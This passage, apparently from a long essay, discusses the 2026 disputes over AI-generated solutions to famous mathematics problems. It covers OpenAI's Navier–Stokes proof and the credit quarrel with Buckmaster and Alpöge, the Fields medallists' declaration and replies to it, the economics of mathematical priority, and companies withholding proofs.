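Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree about how much people helped the model. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that it had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says its staff chose easier problems, moved agents and passed ideas around, which makes "little" hard to defend. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz reports that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared their role to a bumblebee's. But Bubeck also says that nobody on the team had research-level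 knowledge of fluid dynamics. If so, they managed the search well without supplying the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the paper's author, but that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

The most serious question is whether OpenAI's model trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. Buckmaster says they put all of them into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, though he stressed that he did not know whether it had and was accusing nobody. OpenAI replied publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair released it, and that nobody had accessed their specific user data. It added that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from their use of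 its products had helped to improve its models. Alpöge gave the company credit for admitting this.

The two sides also give different accounts of OpenAI's offers. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it proposed a joint announcement that would recognize their priority, and offered to show them its prompts and later the proof. When it emerged that they had solved only Euler, the two sides discussed other arrangements. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out the competing versions:

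- Altman says OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they should receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes paper.
- Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal from authorship because he worked for Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster turned down both proposals he received.
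- Bubeck denies asking anyone to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, particularly as the pair had used internal Anthropic models. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he withdrew at once.

Nobody has independently checked these accounts of private conversations, but both sides describe OpenAI as willing to give away a great deal of academic credit. Bubeck's first message promised the pair all the accolades for the result. The company would have lost little by this, because it wanted to show what its model could do. It would have been strange, though, for mathematicians to accept credit for a theorem they had not proved. In the end OpenAI recognized the pair's priority on Euler with a force and claimed Navier–Stokes for itself.

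The pair had meant to spend weeks on a readable write-up. Instead they published in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

### A rumour is information

A problem is easier to solve if you know somebody else has solved it, as Tartaglia found with the cubic. Willison compares the Navier–Stokes case to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. A company with thousands of agents still has to decide where to use them, and it can learn from a rumour which problem is worth several million dollars.

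This rumour was of limited use, though, because nobody had solved Navier–Stokes. Anyone who believed that Claude had proved it "true" would have concentrated on statements A and B, but the agents succeeded with C and D. If OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour led it to spend more but gave the agents no mathematical information. They still had to find the proof, so the result is strong evidence of what the whole system could do with that much computing.

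It is much weaker evidence of how often the system succeeds. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems, "a few" other important ones and an unspecified number of easier ones. It took agents away from the other five Millennium problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising, so one in six would be a misleading success rate. We can't tell from this how close the agents were on those five, or whether another 130 billion tokens would have helped.

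Tao wrote that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort (quoted in Willison, 2026). A declaration by Fields Medal winners soon included his wider objections to solving famous problems this way.

### Drafts as a source of contamination

Even an open problem, which is supposed to be safe from contamination, can be contaminated before the public knows that anyone has made progress on it. Mathematicians usually find a result some time before they publish it, and they increasingly spend that time working with AI. For the three weeks after 15 August, the pair's Euler proof was not on the public web, but by Buckmaster's account it was in their Codex sessions.

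Whether a company may train on such drafts depends on the account. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Popular AI says the same default applies to personal use of Codex. De-identifying a draft removes the author's name but can leave the whole argument intact. A developer might train a model on the text directly, or might turn users' questions into practice problems, which would make the model better at that kind of mathematics without training it on the draft. Willison complains that users cannot tell from the usual phrase, "used to improve model performance", which of these will happen.

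The dates do not establish whether OpenAI trained the model on the pair's drafts. When Buckmaster read that OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, he took it as an admission that the company had used data from after the pair's breakthrough. That doesn't follow, because a company can start training on text it collected months earlier. But drafts from those earlier months could also have been useful, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the date of its newest training data.

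Bubeck acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. After reading part of the proof, Alpöge thought it looked more like one he and Buckmaster had kept private than like the Euler proof they had published. Some similarity was likely even without copying, because both groups relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's publicly available work.

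There are also good reasons to doubt that the drafts explain OpenAI's success. The drafts contained no proof of the full Navier–Stokes problem, because the pair had none. The pair believed they had a proof for an easier version of the equations, but had not finished checking it. OpenAI's agents had also settled the Euler problem without a force, which the pair had not done, and Bubeck said the agents' method was totally different from theirs. A model that could do this was capable of hard mathematics in this field. Training on the drafts might have made it faster or helped it find the right approach, but is unlikely to be the main reason it succeeded.

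OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents had no live access to the web. This is evidence against deliberate copying during the four days, but it has no bearing on what the model learned in training. TNW lists the facts that would help: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI was allowed to train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain. The pair can answer the first question themselves. If they used only accounts excluded from training, most of the worry would disappear. If not, OpenAI could search its training data for distinctive passages from the drafts, but outsiders would have to trust its report of the results.

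### Should a proof come with a record?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Woit proposed that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science. Anyone who uses AI agents to prove something would have to publish a detailed account of their method, including the agents, the training data, the prompts and the dates. He argued that other mathematicians could then learn the method, and that the record would help settle disputes over priority. It would also let journals treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that depended on human insight.

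Woit had at first complained that such announcements came with no information about how the company got the result. A correspondent then pointed him to OpenAI's write-up, which describes the stages of the work, the number of agents and the tokens they used. It does not include the full prompts or the logs, and contains very little about the training data.

Several readers of Woit's blog objected. One, Andrew, argued that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors to explain an idea that came to them during a chore. Another, George, asked whether someone who finds a counterexample that everyone can verify has any duty to say how. Michael Bussmann pointed out that even with a complete record, most people couldn't repeat the work because they don't have $10 million to spend on computing, just as few physicists could rebuild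 a particle collider from a published paper. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to understand the new tools well enough to decide how to deal with them, and that reproducibility was not his aim.

The objectors are right that a theorem Lean has checked is true whether the idea came from a model, a rumour or somebody's private draft, provided the formal statement is the intended one. But mathematicians don't usually publish a proof as a measurement of anything, whereas OpenAI also presented this one as evidence of its models' progress, which Lean can't check. The claim that the model solved the problem without help is about an experiment, and readers can't judge it without knowing how the company ran that experiment.

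The same standard would apply to Anthropic. Another commenter on Woit's blog complained that Alpöge had not released prompts or transcripts for the results he obtained with Claude, including the Jacobian counterexample. A different commenter doubted that mathematicians could make either company comply, since universities provide only a small part of the companies' income.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence formed to advise OpenAI on releasing its results. It later asked companies to publish details of how they obtain such results and to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

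## What a proof is worth: the Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using major open problems as a benchmark. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on his blog (Tao, 2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. The medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems. They object because they think a solution matters mainly for what people learn from it.

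### The argument

The declaration is short, and its reasoning goes like this:

1. Mathematicians try to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Other sciences depend on the tools they build in the process.
2. Famous problems are landmarks. Until recently, anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign that understanding had grown.
3. Other mathematicians then discussed the solution, simplified it and connected it to what they knew, until a student could learn it from a textbook.
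4. Solving problems is therefore only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.
5. AI companies can now produce solutions without the work that used to come before and after them. If they keep doing so faster and faster, they "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

The last step combines two claims. The first is that a solved problem no longer shows that anybody understands more than before. This is another instance of Goodhart's law, and it is hard to dispute. The second is that mathematics will suffer, which needs a separate argument because a measure can stop working without harming what it measures.

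Tao and the other signatories give several reasons to expect harm. Companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Teachers lose problems they would have used to develop students' skills. And an idea from an AI will never become part of what people know unless mathematicians are willing to develop it and pass it on.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture offers some evidence on both sides. Mathematicians started improving the result within days, so an AI's solution can prompt new research. But nine of them had first simplified and explained the model's argument, which is the work the medallists fear will disappear.

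The declaration makes no specific demands, such as a pause or the release of companies' models. It ends by saying that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) objects that the medallists give no argument for this. He expects AI to benefit economics enormously in ways economists can't foresee, though he is uneasy about a future in which fewer of them carry the field's ideas in their heads.

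### How Thurston emptied a field

The medallists' distinction between solving and understanding is much older than language models. Its best-known statement is the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* by the American topologist William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist. Thurston proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics instead of how they prove theorems. He mentioned beginners in programming who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the list. He also discussed the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a massive computer calculation. He thought people were unhappy because they still wanted a proof that a person could understand, and that few of them doubted the result.

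Thurston argued from his own career that theorems can do harm. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, but he was sure that plenty of interesting questions remained.

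He blamed his papers for relying on background that few readers had, which made the proofs very hard for newcomers to learn. He also blamed his assumption that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he did the opposite. He sent notes on his way of thinking to about 1,200 people every couple of months. He was also deliberately slow to publish proofs so that others could find their own, and this time the subject flourished.

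One man's recollections of two subjects he was central to don't prove much, since the subjects differed in other ways and fashions in mathematics change for many reasons. But the foliation story supports the declaration with a case in which correct theorems came so fast, and in such a difficult form, that people abandoned a subject with plenty left to discover. It also shows that this can happen without AI.

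According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), readers often forget that Thurston was defending himself in the essay against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. A year earlier, they had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example, because he had given inspiring hints without publishing the full proof. Thurston replied that he had explained the proof to experts at length, that he and others had since documented it, and that nobody in the field was asking for missing details.

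Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, granted that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. But they warned that someone of his extraordinary ability should be careful not to assume that others could manage with informal explanations. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, add that his essay has hundreds of citations, but that equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers describe a very different practice.

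Thurston wrote that he had managed to avoid "the two worst possible outcomes". One was to keep his discovery to himself, perhaps in the hope of using it to prove something bigger. The other was to present a theory that hardly anybody could learn, even though nobody could find fault with it. An AI company can cause either outcome, by withholding a proof or by publishing hundreds of unreadable ones at once, and pressure to stop withholding proofs may push it towards publishing unreadable ones. The comparison is imperfect because Thurston shared his way of thinking and held back proofs, whereas an AI company usually publishes the proof and keeps the model that found it private.

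### Why nobody sells theorems

Thurston thought mathematicians cared too much about "theorem-credits". But they have to be paid somehow, and a theorem is very hard to sell.

A theorem may take years to find, but any number of people can then use it at the same time without using it up. Once the proof is public, its author can't stop or charge them.

A proof is no easier to sell before publication, for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. If a mathematician offers to sell a proof that a conjecture is false, the buyer can check the proof only by reading it. Even the offer reveals something, because the buyer now knows to look for a counterexample.

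Inventors of machines can patent a design, which lets them reveal it and still charge for its use, but patent law generally excludes mathematics as such. The European Patent Convention does not count mathematical methods as inventions, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a way for computers to convert numbers from one notation to another. An application of mathematics can still qualify. MIT patented RSA encryption in 1983, but the patent covered a system for sending messages, and anyone could still use the number theory behind it.

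So mathematicians get their reward from being first to publish. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists come to own a discovery only by giving it away, since they get credit for being first once they publish. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in 1994 why this reward works. Employers can't easily observe how hard or how well a researcher works, but they can see who published first. Recognition leads to jobs and grants, and because nobody can claim it without revealing the result, researchers have a reason to publish quickly. Tartaglia had the opposite incentive, since the contests of his time rewarded him for knowing a rule that nobody else knew.

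The priority system gives very little to whoever finishes second, even with a clearer proof, and it neglects work that isn't a theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), Bessis summed up his profession's unwritten rules: definitions earn nothing, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems. He built his reputation by solving a well-known problem about reflection groups, but he is prouder of two earlier definitions, one of which was the key to the proof. They appeared in a paper that he never submitted to a journal.

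Bessis also describes claiming what he considers his best theorem without proving it in public. He had already left academia, and he put the theorem on the last slide of a conference talk as an informal remark, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. Later he realized that by claiming it he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Any company that announces a proof without showing it risks the same effect.

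AI makes the drawbacks worse because it easily produces the one thing the system rewards. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should give up what they call an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication lists. They suggest that universities judge candidates more by talks, discussion, mentoring and oral examinations.

### What the companies gain

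The Navier–Stokes proof cost OpenAI more than the prize it could have won, so the company's reward must have come from somewhere else.

The most obvious gain is publicity. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett describes companies racing to solve the best-known open problems to show off their models. Mathematicians have sometimes helped. Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before he signed the declaration, and has since called it "that infamous advertisement".

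A proof may also help to sell a model to customers who will never need proofs. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted ten days after the declaration, said that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications and that responsible development of these abilities matters beyond mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof might reasonably impress a customer with a difficult engineering problem, though it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on work that is harder to check.

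Mathematics also helps companies develop new models. In October OpenAI said it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences so that it could build tools for those fields faster. A company can also train its models on problems whose solutions Lean can check.

Anthropic also has investors to consider. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It can therefore consider mathematicians' concerns, but must weigh them against stockholders' financial interests. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut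 overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) reports that the announcement came just after a debut that valued the company at $1.8 trillion. This was too late to raise the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares, though shareholders may still benefit.

Recruitment probably matters as well, though this is a guess. Both companies employ research mathematicians, and hiring more is presumably easier for a company whose model has just solved a Millennium problem.

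A company gets most of these gains when it announces a result. It gets little more from the years of simplifying and teaching that mathematicians value, so it has little commercial reason to pay for them. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, and to improve the citations and explanations in its papers. These promises address part of the medallists' complaint, but the company gave no amounts or dates.

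### Three results and their uses

The conflict between mathematicians and companies depends partly on what other people can do with a result. They can do very different things with a theorem about the zeta function, a theorem about multiplying matrices and the factorization of a 270-digit number.

The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the points where it equals 0, control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that these zeros all lie on the vertical line at 1/2. Before Claude proved this, AI had proved that none of them is more than 3/8 from the line, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The strip from 7/8 to 1 therefore contains no zeros.

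The width of the strip determines how accurately mathematicians can count primes. If no zero lies beyond 7/8, the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about

$$x^{7/8}$$

ignoring some smaller factors. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, so the error is at most around 10⁷⁰. Under the Riemann hypothesis the exponent drops to 1/2 and the error to around 10⁴⁰.

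Number theorists had wanted a strip like this for more than a century, but it has little use outside their field. Encryption software needs large primes, but it finds them by testing one number at a time. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not by itself break encryption, though some people believe it would. A codebreaker with a fast method that depended on the hypothesis could already use it without a proof that it always works.

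Matrix multiplication looks much more practical, because training and running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n grids takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n makes eight times as much work. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the eight to seven, and later methods brought it down to about 5.2, at least for enormous grids. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's AI proved in November that the best possible exponent is 9/4, which means that even with the best methods, doubling n makes about 4.8 times as much work as the grids get large.

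"In the long run" is an important qualification. The exponent describes how the work grows as n increases without limit, and leaves out any fixed cost factor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a method needs a million times n^(9/4) steps. It beats the school method only when

$$10^6\, n^{9/4} < n^3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > (10^6)^{4/3} = 10^8$$

A grid with 100 million rows and columns has 10¹⁶ entries. The grids inside language models have thousands or tens of thousands of rows, so the theorem has not yet led to a faster program. It is still useful to researchers, many of whom had expected the exponent to be 2 and can now stop looking for a method that achieves it.

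OpenAI lost nothing commercially by publishing this. If its model had found a way to make real training runs 20% faster, the company could have saved a great deal of money by using it privately, and publishing it would have helped competitors. Outsiders should therefore expect AI companies to be much more open about theorems than about useful programs, even when the same model finds both.

The third result had immediate consequences. RSA encryption is safe only as long as nobody can factor the large number that each user makes public, and cryptographers track progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits, or binary digits, since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes two new records in September. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen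 Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

The agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. They discovered no new theorem. Anybody can check the answer by multiplying the two factors. Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of these chips.

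This is the least valuable of the three by the medallists' standard, because mathematicians learned almost nothing about numbers from it, but it is by far the most important for someone whose equipment still uses a 1024-bit key.

Practical value can also come late, through understanding. Recht (2026), in *Applied Pure Mathematics*, describes compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Its theorems assumed things that engineers could not verify or afford, but they still gave people principles for designing new equipment and algorithms, and the work led to faster MRI scans. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects something similar from OpenAI's October results. He knew of no direct applications but was sure that some would follow once mathematicians had understood the new ideas. If he is right, even people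 who care only about applications have a reason to want proofs that humans can read, unless AI also takes over applying the ideas.

### When possible harm is a reason to wait

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. The delay makes sense if publication would give attackers something they could not soon get elsewhere, and if somebody can use the time to protect people. Without a deadline, the manufacturer might never fix the flaw.

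Neither the zeta theorem nor the matrix exponent meets these conditions, since nobody could use either to hurt anyone. The factors of RSA-896 don't meet them either, because a challenge number protects no secrets. The adapted software is a harder case because an attacker could try it on real 1024-bit keys. But the owners of those keys had plenty of warning, since the US standards agency NIST had told federal agencies to stop using such keys for new digital signatures after 2013.

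A fast way to factor 2048-bit numbers would be different. Encryption keys based on these numbers are in use all over the internet and would take years to replace. A company that found one would have good reason to warn governments and software makers before telling the public, and to say as little as possible in the meantime. It could not count on having long before others found it too. GCHQ's lead over outsiders on encryption lasted only a few years, and today a rumour can be enough to start thousands of AI agents on the same problem.

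The danger from a model is separate from the danger from its theorems. OpenAI has said it is working to release the model behind its October results "responsibly". A model that good at mathematics may also be good at breaking into computers, which could justify keeping it internal for a while but would not justify hiding a proof about prime numbers.

Harm to careers is a weaker reason to wait. A doctoral student whose problem an AI has solved will suffer whenever the news comes out, and will waste more months the longer the company waits. A short delay helps only if the company uses it well, for example to write a readable paper or to warn people it knows are working on the problem.

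### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, starts with a story that supports the medallists. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and began by writing down the differences between them:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
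| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that nth powers always end in a constant row, whose value is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, or 6 for cubes. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it.

He disagrees with the idea that understanding is the goal and solving problems only the means. Some mathematicians see it that way, he writes, but others want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He puts himself closer to the second group and does not want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him. He is a member of the advisory group that the company announced four days after his post.

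Gowers is surely right that mathematicians differ, but the medallists' worry is still as serious, because people who love solving problems have even more to lose when a machine solves them first.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) finds the complaint inconsistent. He points out that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium problems, offered $1 million for each and never excluded computers. AI companies, which love benchmarks, responded as one would expect. He adds that mathematicians celebrated when the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved another of the seven, and that people can still learn from a problem after it is solved.

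Gowers's story partly supports him, since Euler had settled the case of cubes about two centuries earlier. But Gowers didn't know that, and he might not have tried if he had. A research student is in a worse position, because she needs new results for a thesis and can't get a doctorate for solving Navier–Stokes again. Mathematicians also spent years absorbing Perelman's proof, and they can't do that for hundreds of proofs at a time.

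Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), arguing that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to algebra and later accepted proofs that relied on computers. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested, and in his view a machine proof that a computer has checked simply gives them more to build on. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge that GPS now handles without anyone regretting the change.

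Thurston had conceded part of this, noting that people sometimes want an established result only to rely on it. But different people understood different parts of the classification, whereas it is possible that nobody understands any part of a new machine proof. The longitude comparison works for those who only want the answer, as sailors did. Few people have a practical need to know whether a fluid's speed can become infinite, so most of what there was to gain from solving Navier–Stokes was understanding.

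Aaronson argues against a stronger position than the medallists', held by a new group called the Association for Human Mathematics. The group condemned OpenAI's October release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replies that anybody may try to solve an open problem, even a hated corporation, and that a ban could not be enforced once ordinary subscribers have the same abilities. He thinks mathematicians who object need to show that restraint would serve the public, not just their own careers. He still wants them to keep pressing the companies to behave better.

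M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, criticizes the profession itself. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but writes that universities have spent decades judging people by how many papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand that their own institutions change what they reward.

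Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion after the October release. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), he says OpenAI's papers contain some tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written". He thinks mathematicians should focus on how they hire, publish and train students, which they control, because they have little influence over trillion-dollar companies. A department could start by hiring someone who had turned one of those papers into a chapter students can read.

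## The proofs OpenAI announced but did not show

On 21 September 2026, fifteen days before its large October release, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it published no details. By then mathematicians had been hearing for about a week that AI companies were withholding results.

### Rumour and confirmation

The early reports were second-hand. On 15 September, a week after the Navier–Stokes proof came out, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that companies were holding back solutions to major problems. The mathematician Scott Armstrong said he had heard of hundreds of proofs that had sat unpublished since July. Neither report included a proof that anyone could check.

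OpenAI then confirmed part of the story. It said that it had begun training the model on 28 August and that, besides Navier–Stokes, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics, or over four a day.

This does not confirm what Armstrong had heard, because a model that started training on 28 August can't have proved anything in July. If there were hundreds of proofs by then, an earlier model or another company's model must have found them. That is possible, since OpenAI published ten results on 1 August and must have had at least a few unpublished ones in July, but ten results don't show that there were hundreds.

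OpenAI can have kept its October results to itself for at most 39 days, because they came from the model it began training on 28 August and it published them on 6 October. If Armstrong's information was right, the July proofs had gone unpublished for at least two months by then.

### Were there good reasons to wait?

OpenAI held results back partly because earlier ones had met with hostility. Within a week of its August release, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians were angry at how the company had handled it. The Navier–Stokes announcement in September caused an even bigger controversy.

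Much of the anger was about how companies published. Martin Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, complained of "abject levels of scholarship" and minimal effort at presentation in work posted on websites the companies control. Spending a few weeks on citations and clear writing would answer this complaint and justify a short delay, but OpenAI does not seem to have used the time that way. One of its October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that for many optimization problems no fast method can beat the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

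Unfinished checking is a better reason, since a false proof of a well-known conjecture wastes the time of everyone who reads it. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of errors less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

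But private checking had missed all of these errors, and they were found within days of publication. A company can also post a draft and say that nobody has checked it yet, so that readers can decide whether to spend time on it. Once a proof has passed Lean, the only thing left to check is that the formal statement is the intended one. The Lean work for Navier–Stokes took OpenAI 17 hours.

OpenAI's own explanation was that the model's pace had surprised the mathematicians on its staff, and that they had been discussing how to inform the community in order to "prepare and adapt the field". They had some cause for concern. In early August, leading mathematicians met in OpenAI's San Francisco offices and discussed what would be left for people to do. The Inquirer (2026) quotes Daniel Litt as fearing that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost". He later saw no guarantee that high-quality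 research would survive.

Two weeks' notice is far too short for a university to change how it trains or hires people, though. It is also hard to adapt when OpenAI's announcement gives only a number, because a mathematician who hears that 100 problems have been solved mainly wants to know whether hers is one of them. The notice did give mathematicians a chance to say beforehand how they wanted the results released.

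### What the delay cost

The most obvious harm is that people keep working on questions somebody has already settled. The file name of the Unique Games proof contains the date 23 September, and OpenAI published the proof 13 days later. Moshkovitz can't have lost much in those 13 days compared with the years she had already spent.

Small losses add up when there are many results. Suppose, for illustration, that five people were working on each of 100 solved problems and that OpenAI kept the solutions private for two weeks. Together, those people would spend 1,000 weeks, or about 20 years, on problems that had already been solved. Not all of that work would be wasted, since people learn things while failing to prove a theorem, and some will want a different proof anyway. Moshkovitz, for example, still suspects there is a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But no law or custom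 requires a company to publish within two weeks. If one kept its results secret for as long as GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret, some researchers would spend a large part of their careers on settled questions.

Doctoral students are more exposed than professors, because a student usually has a few years and one main problem. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval. Aaronson wrote that he no longer had any clue what to tell his own students about careers. Most of this harm comes from what the models can do, and would exist even if every company published its results immediately. Secrecy makes it worse by spreading the risk, since any thesis topic might have been among OpenAI's 100 unnamed problems. If OpenAI had named them, the students working on them would have had bad news, but everybody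 else could have carried on for now. Tartaglia had more information in 1535, because he knew from Fior's boasting which equation somebody could solve.

It was also hard to estimate the risk. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. In October the company reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and described only 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Both announcements may be accurate, since the two rates probably refer to different sets of problems. But a student who took 45% as the chance that the model could solve her problem would have overestimated the risk by a factor of five or more.

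Anyone trying to judge the model had the same trouble. The significance of solving "more than 100 open problems" depends on which problems they are. Adamczewski's best model had also settled more than 100 open conjectures, but many of them were probably obscure. OpenAI's list turned out to include the Unique Games Conjecture, which is far more important, but in September outsiders were told only that the problems were "long-standing". They also could not test the model on their own problems, so they learned that a new ability existed but very little about its limits.

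Keeping the proofs private could also have caused disputes over priority. Suppose a mathematician had published a proof on 1 October of something OpenAI's model had proved on 20 September. By custom she would be first. OpenAI could have produced a file with an earlier date, but OpenAI would have supplied that date itself. The mathematician would also have had a complaint if people assumed that she had heard about the result from someone inside the company.

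A company could establish the date of its proof by publishing an encrypted copy, as First Proof did with its answers, or a short digital fingerprint of the file. Changing a single letter of the file would change the fingerprint, so when the company released the proof, anyone could confirm that it had existed on the earlier date. Dating the proof this way would not help the people still working on the problem.

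### The advisory group

On the day of its announcement, OpenAI said it would consult a new body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The company had originally wanted its own advisory board. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of AGMAI's nine members, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the mathematicians OpenAI approached declined and organized independently because they didn't want any special relationship with the company. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it a little more mildly, saying that they chose independence "in agreement with OpenAI".

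The other members include Hairer, Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organizers of First Proof. They take no payment. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and helps it with computing, legal questions and communications. The group will advise any AI company whose models may have a large effect on mathematics. It publishes its recommendations but has no power over what a company decides.

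Hairer adds that OpenAI had not contacted all nine beforehand, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". That exception is understandable, but if members see results before publication, they presumably can't warn a colleague who is working on the same problem.

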